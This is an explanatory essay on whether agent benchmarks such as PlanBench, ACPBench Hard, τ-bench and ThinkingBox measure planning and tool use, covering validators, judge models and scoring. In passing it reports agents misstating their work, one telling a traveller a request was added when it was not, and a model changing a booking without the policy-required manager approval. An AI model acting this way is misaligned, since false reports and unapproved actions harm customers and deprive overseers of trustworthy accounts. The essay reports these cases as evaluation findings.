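# Do benchmarks show that AI agents can plan and use tools over many steps?

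## What would a benchmark have to show to prove that an agent can plan?

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that acts in a loop. It processes information about its situation, takes an action, receives the result and continues. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, search the web and book travel. Researchers build benchmarks to measure how well agents work. A benchmark, or test suite, is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring each attempt. Developers and evaluators cite the scores as evidence that agents can plan and can use tools, such as search engines and databases, over many steps.

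The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, which stresses independent work on the user's behalf, with Anthropic's, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as a matter of degree and points out that a thermostat would qualify under the traditional definition. The loop definition is narrower because it requires a language model, but it doesn't require the agent to plan.

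### A trip to rebook

Suppose a traveller has a ticket to Lisbon for Thursday afternoon and a hotel from Thursday night, then learns that a meeting has moved to noon on Thursday. The traveller asks an agent to fix the trip for at most €300 extra. The agent looks up the booking, searches for earlier flights, checks the hotel, changes the ticket and sends a confirmation.

Each of those actions is a tool call, a structured request by which an agent runs an outside function. To change the ticket, the model writes the name of the airline's change function, the booking code and the new flight number. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, runs the function and returns the result as text, and the loop repeats. *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2026) splits the skill of tool calling into recognising what a request calls for, selecting the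 function, and matching values to its parameters. An agent that does all of this well can still ruin the trip.

Suppose two flights would arrive in time. Switching to the one on Wednesday evening costs €120, and switching to the one at dawn on Thursday costs €220. The evening flight lands a night early, and the hotel charges €200 for the extra night, so it costs €320 in total, compared with €220 for the dawn flight. The airline allows only one change per ticket, so an agent that switches to the evening flight because of its lower fee has already failed, although nothing has visibly gone wrong yet.

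Planning means choosing a sequence of actions, before or during execution, by working out where the actions lead. Here, the agent has to check the price of the hotel night before buying the ticket. A plan is valid if every action is allowed when the agent takes it and the last state meets the goal. In this case, the goal is a traveller in Lisbon by noon, with a bed for every night and no more than €300 spent. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, contrast planning with a "step-wise greedy policy", which takes whichever action has the best immediate score in the current state. A planner adds up the scores along each path that could follow and compares the totals. A greedy agent would choose the €120 ticket over the €220 one, but a planner would reject it because the hotel night brings the total to €320. Wang and colleagues also equate the greedy policy with the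 ordinary step-by-step reasoning of language models. That claim is disputable, since a model can reason about the hotel in text before it picks a flight, but the contrast between greedy choice and planning does not depend on it.

### From a score to an ability

If an agent passes 85% of a suite of such tasks, whether that shows it can plan depends on whether the suite measures planning. Psychologists and educational testers have long asked whether human examinations measure what they are meant to measure, a property they call construct validity. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of mathematics, where people claim that a system can reason mathematically based on a benchmark of its accuracy at answering maths problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in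 for a phenomenon. For the Lisbon trip, the phenomenon is planning, the task is rebooking, and the metric might be a check of the airline's and hotel's records.

Kane, in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, suggests writing out the argument from responses to conclusions, with every inference and assumption in view, and then asking whether each is plausible. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on the method, separates the inference that a score captures the performance, the inference that it reflects performance across the whole test domain, and the inference that it carries over to real life. An argument of this kind for planning in agents needs four steps:

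1. The scorer is right.
2. The task needs planning.
3. The tasks represent the intended range.
4. Success continues outside the range that the model met in training.

A correct scorer has outcome validity, which *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines as reporting success if and only if the agent solved the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent. The agent may say that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A scorer that looked for the agent's statement would pass an agent that had done nothing. It is just as easy to build a scorer that fails an agent that succeeded. If the scorer for the Lisbon trip accepts only the dawn flight, it fails an agent that found a better connection through Porto.

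Whether the task needs planning is a question of task validity, another term from Zhu and colleagues. A task is valid when an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability under test. If the example had no hotel charge, the cheapest flight would always be the right one, so a greedy agent would pass and the task would test only tool calls. If the booking site went down halfway through, even an excellent planner would fail. In practice no task meets the definition perfectly, because solving it always takes other abilities too, such as reading dates and writing requests in the required format. Bean and colleagues warn that such side demands can distort a measurement when nobody tests them separately.

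Benchmark coverage, meaning how much of the range of relevant tasks a test suite represents, also matters. Bean and colleagues describe the items in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Their example of a bad sample is an exam designed to be taken without a calculator. Such an exam uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a good result would not predict performance on awkward numbers. A rebooking suite drawn from tickets that a help desk closed within five minutes would have a similar fault.

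NIST's *New Report*, from February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the suite, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger population of similar questions. With suitable statistics, an evaluator can estimate generalized accuracy and its uncertainty. But the estimate applies only to similar questions. A thousand rebookings at one airline can measure an agent's success rate there precisely without showing how well it would do at another airline.

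Developers first train a language model on a large, varied body of text, then usually train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example solutions, such as records of successful rebookings. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, and training adjusts it towards behaviour that earned a reward, which might be given when a check confirms that the right reservation exists. Either method can teach the model a routine, such as finding the booking, taking the cheapest flight, extending the hotel and confirming. Training coverage is the range of possible tasks represented in all this training data.

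When tasks resemble those in an agent's training, success is weak evidence of how the agent succeeded, because an agent that repeats a routine and one that works out the consequences may take the same actions. Their behavior diverges under distribution shift, a mismatch between the situations in a model's training and those in which people test or use it. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent fine-tuned only on Delta's website that must then book on Frontier's, where prices, seat selection and payment differ. Shifts can also occur over time. Kapoor and colleagues mention an agent that books flights today and breaks when the site changes its layout.

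Evaluators therefore look for a held-out environment, one that played no part in the training under study. Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general the agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the training material. For a claim about one fixed kind of problem, new problems of that kind are enough. A claim about flight booking in general requires changed conditions, and a claim about web browsing requires tasks the developers did not prepare for. A claim about agents that work across domains requires leaving whole domains out of training. The claim that an agent can plan is close to the most general kind. An environment is no longer held out if test items or their equivalents are in the training data or within the agent's reach during the test. This is called contamination, and it is sometimes unintentional.

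Strength in one of the four steps does not make up for weakness in another. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) proposes that weaknesses at successive stages of an evaluation multiply, though it offers this as a conceptual bound, not a proven theorem. Its stages (generating tasks, simulating users, judging results) differ somewhat from the four steps above, and no one should try to calculate the product for a planning benchmark. But the same reasoning applies, because even a flawless scorer gives no evidence of planning if the tasks don't require any.

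### Two agents with the same score

Two agents can get the same benchmark score even if one is much worse at tasks that don't follow a familiar routine. In a suite of 100 tasks, suppose 80 follow a routine that training covered. Agent P solves 85% of every kind of task, while Agent M solves all 80 routine tasks and 25% of the rest, so both score 85%. On a second suite of 100 tasks, of which only 20 are routine, P would still score 85%, but M would score 40%.

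| Suite | Agent | Routine tasks solved | Other tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 routine, 20 other | P | 68 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 80 routine, 20 other | M | 80 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 85% |
| 20 routine, 80 other | P | 17 of 20 | 68 of 80 | 85% |
| 20 routine, 80 other | M | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 40% |

The agents and the kinds of task are the same across the suites, and only the share of routine tasks differs. If that share is *q*, M scores *q* + 0.25(1 − *q*), or 0.25 + 0.75*q*, so its score falls by 7.5 percentage points for every ten-point drop in *q*. P's score doesn't depend on *q*. The original suite happens to have the value of *q* at which the two agents score the same.

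Running the first suite again would only estimate the same 85% more precisely for both agents. Stricter scoring can even favor the wrong agent. Evaluators sometimes measure reliability with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* separate attempts at a task. If P has an independent 85% chance on each attempt, its pass^3 is 0.85³, or about 61%. M gets every routine task right every time, so its pass^3 is at least 80%. M looks better on this measure because most of the suite consists of routine tasks.

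A separate score for the 20 tasks outside the routine, 17 against 5, would tell them apart. To compute it, an evaluator has to know which tasks those are, which requires knowing something about the training data. Even then, the separate score would not prove that P plans. P might have a larger stock of routines, some of which happen to fit those 20 tasks, and a further shift in the tasks would then lower its score too.

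### Finishing long tasks and planning them

People often confuse the claim that an agent can complete long tasks with the claim that it does so by planning. Length is easier to measure than planning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines a task's horizon as the number of steps it requires, and distinguishes this from how much text the model can attend to at once and from whether information persists between steps. A task with a long horizon may require very little planning. Renaming 500 files takes 500 actions, but the agent can do each one without thinking about later ones. The Lisbon trip takes perhaps six actions, and the whole difficulty lies in one choice near the start.

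Agents may plan well but fail at long tasks, or finish them without planning as they go. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. An agent with a perfect plan of 100 steps, a 99% chance of getting each one right and no way to recover from a mistake will finish about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Its failures would not be evidence that it plans badly. An agent can also finish long tasks by relying on decisions learned in training. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning (RL) as planning done offline, with long-range decisions embedded in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Such an agent might take the dawn flight because evening flights lost reward in training, without checking the price of the hotel.

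One could object that it doesn't matter whether an agent plans if it completes the task, and that nobody can look inside a model and see planning anyway. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, partly agrees. On one account of construct validity, an ability must really exist and must cause the test scores, which Freiesleben finds too demanding for language models. But Freiesleben also faults Kane's approach for saying too little about what the ability is, and would define it by its expected relations to tasks and to other abilities. On this view, talking about capabilities is justified when it helps people describe and predict what a model does. For planning, the most useful prediction is that an agent that works out consequences should cope with new cases where the consequences have changed, provided it can find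 out what they now are.

There is no such reason to expect an agent that relies on stored responses to cope with unfamiliar tasks. Lassiter and Bent repeat an old point that purely reactive agents, which match conditions to ready-made actions, can act only in situations that someone considered in advance. Language models are less rigid, and M does solve a quarter of the unfamiliar tasks, but someone relying on M still needs to know which tasks count as familiar.

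A travel company that handles only routine rebookings should buy M, which never fails at them, while P fails 15 times in 100. A second company has just taken on an airline with different change rules, so four in five of its requests no longer fit the routine. If it reads M's 85% as a measure of planning, it will expect 15 failed trips in every 100 but get 60, and some of those will leave the traveler with a ticket that the airline will not change again.

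## How is planning tested apart from carrying out the plan?

When 60 of every 100 trips fail, the failure rate alone doesn't show why. The agent may have chosen a bad sequence of actions, or chosen a good one and then entered the wrong booking code. Evaluators can separate the two by asking a model for a complete plan and checking it without carrying it out. This requires an exact description of what each action does. Researchers in automated planning, a field much older than language models, have had a standard notation for such descriptions, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), since 1998.

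### A problem with three blocks

A popular test problem in that field is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand stacks blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing rests on it. In one example with three blocks, C starts on A, while A and B stand on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A PDDL description has two parts. The domain gives the kinds of fact and the actions that all Blocksworld problems share, and the problem gives the blocks, the starting state and the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. In the starting state here, C is on A, A and B are on the table, B and C are clear (nothing is on top of them) and the hand is empty. Any fact not listed counts as false, so A is not clear.

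The hand has four actions: it can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack one from another. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. Stacking looks like this in PDDL:

```
(:action stack
  :parameters (?x ?y)
  :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (arm-empty)
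               (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y))))
```

To stack one block on another, the hand must be holding the first block, and the second must be clear. Afterwards, the first block is on the second, the hand is empty and the second block is no longer clear.

The goal consists of two facts, and achieving either one in the fewest actions blocks the other. B and C are both clear, so the hand can put B on C in two actions. But C is still on A, so the hand can't pick up A next. If the hand instead puts A on B first, it unstacks C, puts it down, picks up A and stacks it on B. Every action is allowed, but B is now under A and can't be moved onto C. A valid plan takes six actions: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B.

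A validator is a program that finds such mistakes by simulating the plan. From the starting state, it takes the actions in order, applying each action's effects if its preconditions hold and rejecting the plan if they don't. After the last action, it checks whether the goal facts are true. It would reject the first faulty plan above at the third action. It would accept every action in the second plan, then reject the plan because B is not on C.

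The best-known validator is VAL. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, trace it to the third International Planning Competition, which gave a version of PDDL an exact meaning. Once planning researchers agreed on what a valid plan was, a program could check for one. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that optimisations in VAL's code make it hard to tell whether it follows the definition of PDDL exactly, so it might enforce slightly different rules. This is unlikely to matter for a plan of six moves with three blocks, and few scorers of any kind come closer to outcome validity than VAL.

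### PlanBench

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) applied this method to language models in *PlanBench*. They objected that most claims about planning in these models rested on common-sense tasks, where it is hard to tell whether a model is planning or retrieving something from its training text. In PlanBench, a program generates random problems and turns them into English with fixed templates. The model receives the rules, usually with a solved example, and then a new problem. Another program translates the model's answer back into formal actions for the validator. The main problem sets contain 600 Blocksworld problems and 285 Logistics problems, in which trucks and planes move packages between cities. Other versions disguise the names.

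The validator can accept a plan that differs from the reference plan. In one published example, the goal is to put an orange block on a red one, and the reference plan has four actions. GPT-4's plan had six because it first moved the red block to the table, which was unnecessary but legal, so the plan counted as a success. The same plan would fail PlanBench's second test, which asks for the most efficient plan. The other six tests cover related skills, such as finding the fault in a plan, predicting the state after a series of actions, and replanning when something unexpected happens.

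GPT-4 produced valid plans for 206 of the 600 Blocksworld problems, or 34.3%. Newer models can score much higher. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 97% or more for Gemini-3-flash on each of four PlanBench problem sets. GPT-4's results on the other tests were uneven. It correctly predicted the state after a series of actions in only 31.8% of cases, although Valmeekam and colleagues class this as a simpler task than planning. Working out where actions lead is also the core of planning as defined here. GPT-4 did better, at 58.6%, when judging whether a given plan would work and explaining any fault.

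### One ability or two?

ACPBench Hard, a newer benchmark, takes this division further. It splits planning into eight subtasks, each with 130 questions drawn from 13 PDDL domains, and asks for open-ended answers. Applied to the three blocks, the subtasks look like this:

| Subtask | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Which actions are allowed now? | Unstack C from A; pick up B |
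| Progression | What changes if the hand unstacks C? | The hand holds C; A becomes clear |
| Reachability | Which fact can never become true? | A is on A |
| Action reachability | Which action can never become allowed? | Stack A on A |
| Landmarks | Which fact must become true in every valid plan? | A is clear |
| Validation | Which action in this plan fails first? | The third, picking up A |
| Justification | Which actions can this plan do without? | Any move that the goal doesn't need |
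| Next action | Which action brings the goal closer? | Unstack C from A |

Models do much better on some subtasks than on others. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because the subtasks draw on two distinct abilities, rather than because some questions are harder. They tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning step by step first, and keeping notes in files as an agent.

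Huang and colleagues use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each test-taker has one ability θ, each question has one difficulty *b*, and the probability of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)). A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Huang and colleagues compared this form with versions that have two, three or four abilities. In the version they prefer, each question has a separate difficulty for each of two abilities, and the probability of a right answer is the product of the two resulting probabilities. A model with a 90% chance on one and a 20% chance on the other has an 18% chance of getting the question right, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

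This version predicted 86.1% of the answers held back from the fitting, compared with 84.7% for the one-ability version. The first ability, called operational reasoning, matters most for applicability, progression and validation, and it rose with model size and with step-by-step reasoning. The second, structural enumeration, matters most for landmarks and the two kinds of reachability, and it stayed roughly flat. If this version is right, a rising average score could hide an ability that isn't improving.

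The statistics support two abilities less firmly than the paper suggests. One of its criteria is BIC, which penalises extra parameters more heavily as the sample grows. Lower values are better, and the published BIC is lower for two abilities (21,408) than for one (21,460). But the published values match the formula only for a sample of nine, while the comparison involved 27 test-takers (nine models under three conditions). With 27, BIC would be lower for one ability (roughly 22,660) than for two (roughly 23,800). AIC, which penalises extra parameters less, and the held-out predictions still support two abilities.

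The alternative that Huang and colleagues reject, in which strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other, also has a problem. Its formula adds a model's two abilities and subtracts a single difficulty. Because the two abilities enter only as a sum, this alternative is equivalent to the one-ability version and could hardly have done better. A fairer alternative would let each question weight the two abilities differently.

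The experiments are more informative than the curve-fitting. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on reachability rose from 55% to 70% when it was given a computed list of everything that could become true in a problem. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference, and a corrupted list lowered accuracy to well below 55%. The model could not reliably produce the list itself. It scored 35% when it had to write its own program to generate the list, compared with 57% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

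But if the same missing ability limited performance on all three structural subtasks, the same kind of help should have improved all three. Accuracy on landmarks barely changed (54% with ordinary reasoning, 52% with the list), and accuracy on action reachability rose only from 7% to 10%. The landmark result may be because a list of reachable facts doesn't directly reveal landmarks. The action reachability result is harder to explain, since the list for that subtask contained the reachable actions themselves. Across the models, only about 3% of open-ended action reachability answers were correct, so that form of the subtask is too hard to show much about whether an ability grows. Models scored about 63% on yes-or-no questions for the same subtask, though guessing alone would account for a fair share of that.

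There is good reason to report the subtasks separately, but the evidence for exactly two abilities is weaker and comes from models well below the current frontier.

### Plans written in ordinary language

Most tasks people give agents don't come with a PDDL file. Google's Natural Plan benchmark describes trips, meetings and calendars in English and gives one reference answer for each problem. La Malfa and colleagues had trouble with those answers while testing a system in which language models translate requests into PDDL for a conventional planner to solve.

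Some calendar problems had several valid solutions but only one reference answer. In trip planning, the trouble was how to count a travel day. Suppose a traveller wants three days in Vienna and three in Prague, and has five days in all. This works if the day of the flight counts for both cities. If it counts only for the city of departure, the trip needs six days. The reference answers use the first rule, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini used the second and lost marks for it. GPT-5.4 got 5.3% on trip planning and Gemini-3-flash got 98.4%, although both got about 85% on meeting planning. A gap that large seems more likely to come from different ways of counting days than from a difference in planning ability, but La Malfa and colleagues confirmed which rule a model used only for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini.

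They also doubt that these tasks test planning in the classical sense. Finding a free slot in three calendars requires satisfying several conditions at once, but it involves no actions that change what is possible later.

When there is no validator, evaluators often ask another language model to judge the plan. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge the same GPT-5.4 answers three times. The success rate for meeting planning varied by 12 percentage points across the three rounds, and the average over seven sets of problems was 6.8 points. Logistics varied by 10 points, although it comes from PlanBench, where a validator would give the same result every time. Averaging repeated judgments can reduce this noise, but it can't correct the errors of a judge that is unable to solve the problem itself.

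Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, accept this weakness in exchange for more realistic tasks. Their benchmark has 4,209 cases in 22 domains, some with images or video. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lengthened many of the source tasks and invented extra tools for them, and people checked the results. Nobody can run a plan that uses invented tools, so a judge model decides whether it is sound, with a reference plan as a guide. The judge may accept a different plan that works. (Sun and colleagues list PlanBench among the benchmarks that assume a single correct answer, which is a mistake, as GPT-4's detour with the red block shows.)

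The cases fall into five settings. In 1,109 cases, the model writes a complete plan before any step is carried out. In 900, it sees a partly completed task, including the tools' replies, and gives the next one to three actions. Another 1,500 include irrelevant tools that look useful. In 300, a tool returns an error and a substitute is available. The last 400 tasks are impossible, and the model should refuse them. The table gives results for four of the twelve models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

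| Model | Complete plan correct | Next actions correct | Switched to the substitute tool | Refused when information was missing | Refused when a needed tool was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 76.3% | 40% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 78.0% | 43% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 42.3% | 39% | 30% |

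All twelve models did worse on complete plans than on next actions, and the gap was widest for the weaker models. GPT-4o often chose a sensible next action but rarely put together a whole plan. Irrelevant tools lowered the scores of some strong models when they had to plan everything in advance. GPT-5 fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 77.2% to 69.9%. The low refusal rates show that models planned around facts or tools they didn't have. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the impossible cases, so refusal rates on those cases should be compared with rates on solvable ones. The broken-tool cases allow a rough comparison because a substitute was available, and no model refused more than 2% of them.

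Sun and colleagues then tested whether better plans lead to better results when carried out. They took 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, a test of tool use in conversation, and 200 from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Three models each wrote a plan and carried it out. In a second run, Gemini 3 Pro criticised the same plan using the benchmark's error categories, and the model revised it before acting. Revision raised the ToolSandbox score by 3.4 to 5.5 points out of 100 and the average τ²-bench reward by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

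The gains are consistent but much smaller than the improvement in the plans themselves. On τ²-bench, the share of plans judged correct rose by 30 to 40 points. Either much of what the judge objected to didn't matter in practice, or execution failed for other reasons. The experiment shows that criticism from a strong model helps, but showing that models with higher scores on the benchmark make better agents would require comparing scores and results across many models.

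### When the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues instead supplied the plan and measured only execution. They gave models a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "river" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after those two words is 7. The model is given both the plan (the words) and the knowledge it needs (the dictionary), so it has nothing to decide.

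All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

Part of the explanation is that small errors compound, as in the earlier example of a 100-step plan. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and the model never recovers from a mistake, the chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, the chance of completing 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance falls to one half after about ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps, which is 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

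Neither assumption holds for real agents. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer wrong totals, and models made more errors at turn 100 when the record contained more of them. This happened even with larger models, but not with Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before answering. Such reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single reply. GPT-5 handled 2,176 additions in one reply with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432. Agents can also improve their chance of success by correcting their errors. If an agent with 95% accuracy per step corrects half its errors, its effective accuracy is 97.5%, and its chance of completing 20 steps successfully rises from 36% to about 60%.

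Not every per-step score compounds like this. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, GPT-5 scored 77.4% for next actions. Compounded over a 12-step plan, that score would predict about 5% correct complete plans, but the actual figure was 74.5%. The two settings present different information and the judge applies different tests, so neither number is the *p* in the formula.

An agent that completes 36% of its 20-step tasks might plan perfectly but have a 5% chance of slipping at each step. It might instead carry out every plan perfectly but choose a valid one only 36% of the time, or succeed about 60% of the time at both planning and execution. These cases need different remedies, and an evaluator can tell them apart by running the same tasks again with a valid plan supplied. Planning was the main obstacle if success rises to 90%, and execution was if it stays near 36%. The comparison is harder when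 a task has several good plans, because an agent may depart from the supplied one and still be right, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. The location of the first mistake also helps, because random slips can happen anywhere in the Lisbon trip, while a planning failure will usually appear at the ticket change.

Tests that ask only for a plan also have this problem, since the model has to keep track of the state while writing. The Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, takes at least 1,023 moves with ten disks. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would write a perfect solution about 36% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), took the collapse of models on longer puzzles as evidence of a limit on reasoning. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models follow the correct plan for many steps before they slip. That reply is fair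 for the Tower of Hanoi, where a short rule generates every move, but weaker for Blocksworld, where a plan can begin with legal and even useful moves and still fail to reach the goal, as when it puts B on C too early.

Some newer tests record both the plan and its execution. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (Jobs, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, 2025) connects an agent to a simulated Blocksworld with 50 scenarios, some impossible and some with hidden blocks. In the demonstration, the agent looks up the rules, writes a plan and submits it to a checking tool, which returns the first invalid action and the reason it is invalid. Once the plan passes, the agent carries it out one tool call at a time. An evaluator who keeps every draft can see whether the first plan was valid, whether the checker's message led to a repair, and whether the agent then did what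 it had planned. Judging the agent only by its final success rate would credit it with catching mistakes that the checker found.

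## How is multi-step tool use tested, and what does a pass record?

Most tests of tool use give the agent a request and some tools, let it work, and score either the calls it made or the records it left behind. They don't ask the agent for a plan. For customer service, the best-known tests of this kind are τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, a policy document sets out what the agent may do, and the tools read and change a database. The score is based on the database's final state. In τ²-bench, the customer can also act on the environment it shares with the agent.

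Microsoft's ThinkingBox follows the same design on a larger scale, with 507 tasks for five fictional organisations, including a hotel chain, an insurer and a bank. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes one of the hotel tasks from start to finish.

### A request for a quiet room

A model playing a traveller messages the hotel's support agent about an upcoming booking and asks for a quiet room. At this point the booking's list of special requests is empty, and a support ticket is open. The message doesn't include the booking reference or explain what the traveller means by quiet. The model has both facts in private notes and gives them only when the agent asks.

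The agent has 28 tools that read the hotel's records, 10 that change them, and a 3,684-word policy. In a successful run, it might ask for the booking reference, fetch the booking, add a request for a room away from elevators and ice machines, mark the ticket as solved, and tell the traveller that the room depends on availability. It could also open the ticket first or repeat a lookup after a temporary error.

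When the conversation ends, a program computes a hash of the final database and of the expected one, and checks that they match. A hash is a short code that changes if any record changes, so the agent fails if it doesn't make the request. It also fails if it accidentally changes another guest's booking, even if it makes the correct request. The warning about availability isn't recorded in the database, so a judge model answers one yes-or-no question about it. The software then discards the session, and the next attempt starts from the original records.

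Microsoft reports a run in which the agent collected the reference, checked the reservation and told the traveller it had added the request, although the request list was still empty.

This task needs very little planning. Once the agent has the reference, each action is fairly obvious and none rules out a later one. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes another hotel task in which order matters more. A traveller wants to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B, a model anyone can download, made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. It also refunded money and marked the ticket as solved. But the policy states the order, so even here the agent has to follow a rule rather than work out a consequence for itself.

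### Four ways to score a run

The simplest method compares the agent's calls with the expected ones. The usual example is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which ranks models on how well they write tool calls. RLHF Book's *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents* describes its check as an exact match on the tool's name and arguments. This is a good test of whether a model can write a call, but a weak test of planning. In the Lisbon example, the call that switches the traveller to the evening flight uses the right function and booking code and a real flight number, but the flight is the wrong one. Checking against a list of expected calls would catch that error, but it would also reject the better connection through Porto.

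Scoring the final state avoids that problem. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) has 224 tasks on working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file store Box and the project tracker Linear. Its software copies every table before and after the run, lists the records that the agent added, deleted or changed, and checks this list against the task's conditions. The agent can take any route, and the scorer can catch damage to unrelated records because the list covers all the tables.

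The weakness is that different processes can leave identical records. In one Agent-Diff task, the agent has to find two copies of a file about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis, delete the misfiled one, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. A file on that subject almost certainly mentions Argentina, so an agent that adds the tag without opening the file leaves the same records as one that reads it first, and gets the same score. Similarly, the traveller ends up on the dawn flight whether the agent compared the total costs or picked that flight by default.

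A third method grades the trajectory, which is the full sequence of calls. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has 5,670 requests for 1,228 tools, each with a reference trajectory, usually of three to ten or more calls. It separately scores whether the agent used exactly the reference tools, what share of them it used, and whether the arguments were right. A judge model also rates whether the trajectory would satisfy the request. Separate scores help show where an agent went wrong. For example, an agent that looks up the hotel price, ignores it and books the evening flight uses the same tools as one that books the dawn flight, but with different arguments.

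The structure of the tasks limits what these scores can show. In TRAJECT-Bench's parallel requests, every call is independent of the others, so the agent has no order to work out. In its sequential requests, each call supplies an input for the next. One chain goes from a city to a hotel's location to the hotel's details. An agent can complete such a chain without looking ahead, by calling whichever relevant tool it has the inputs for. A test of planning would need tasks in which some of the calls that are possible early on are mistakes.

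ToolSandbox (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2025) accepts any trajectory but checks for milestones along the way as well as at the end. For the Lisbon trip, a milestone could require the agent to look up the price of the extra night before changing the ticket. This would catch an agent that picked the right flight without checking that price. However, the evaluator has to know in advance which intermediate steps every good solution needs.

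*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the four main examples that scores planning separately, and it relies on a judge model to do so. Its name comes from the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The benchmark connects agents to 28 live services with 250 tools and gives them 104 tasks. Its instructions omit tool names and the steps to take, and each task includes ten irrelevant services. Fixed rules check whether each call names a real tool, has arguments of the right form and runs without an error. The judge model then scores task completion, tool choice and planning.

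A model used as a judge can detect problems that no rule anticipates, such as a pointless detour. But it is given only the calls and the text around them, so a familiar routine carried out smoothly can look like good planning. Judges are also inconsistent. La Malfa and colleagues had the same model judge the same plans three times, and its judgments varied. MCP-Bench shuffles the judge's instructions and averages several scores, which reduces this variation but not any consistent preference for trajectories that look tidy. Many MCP-Bench tasks also consist largely of gathering information, such as finding research papers, drug trials and safety reports on a melanoma mutation, and an agent that makes a poor search in such a task can search again.

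### Passing once and passing every time

A single pass may also be luck. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task. The benchmark-wide figure is the average across tasks.

An agent with a 90% chance of solving each task has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or about 43%. A second agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. Both average 90% on a single attempt. For any average *p*, pass^*k* can range from *p*^*k*, as with the first agent, to *p*, as with the second, depending on how unevenly success is spread across the tasks.

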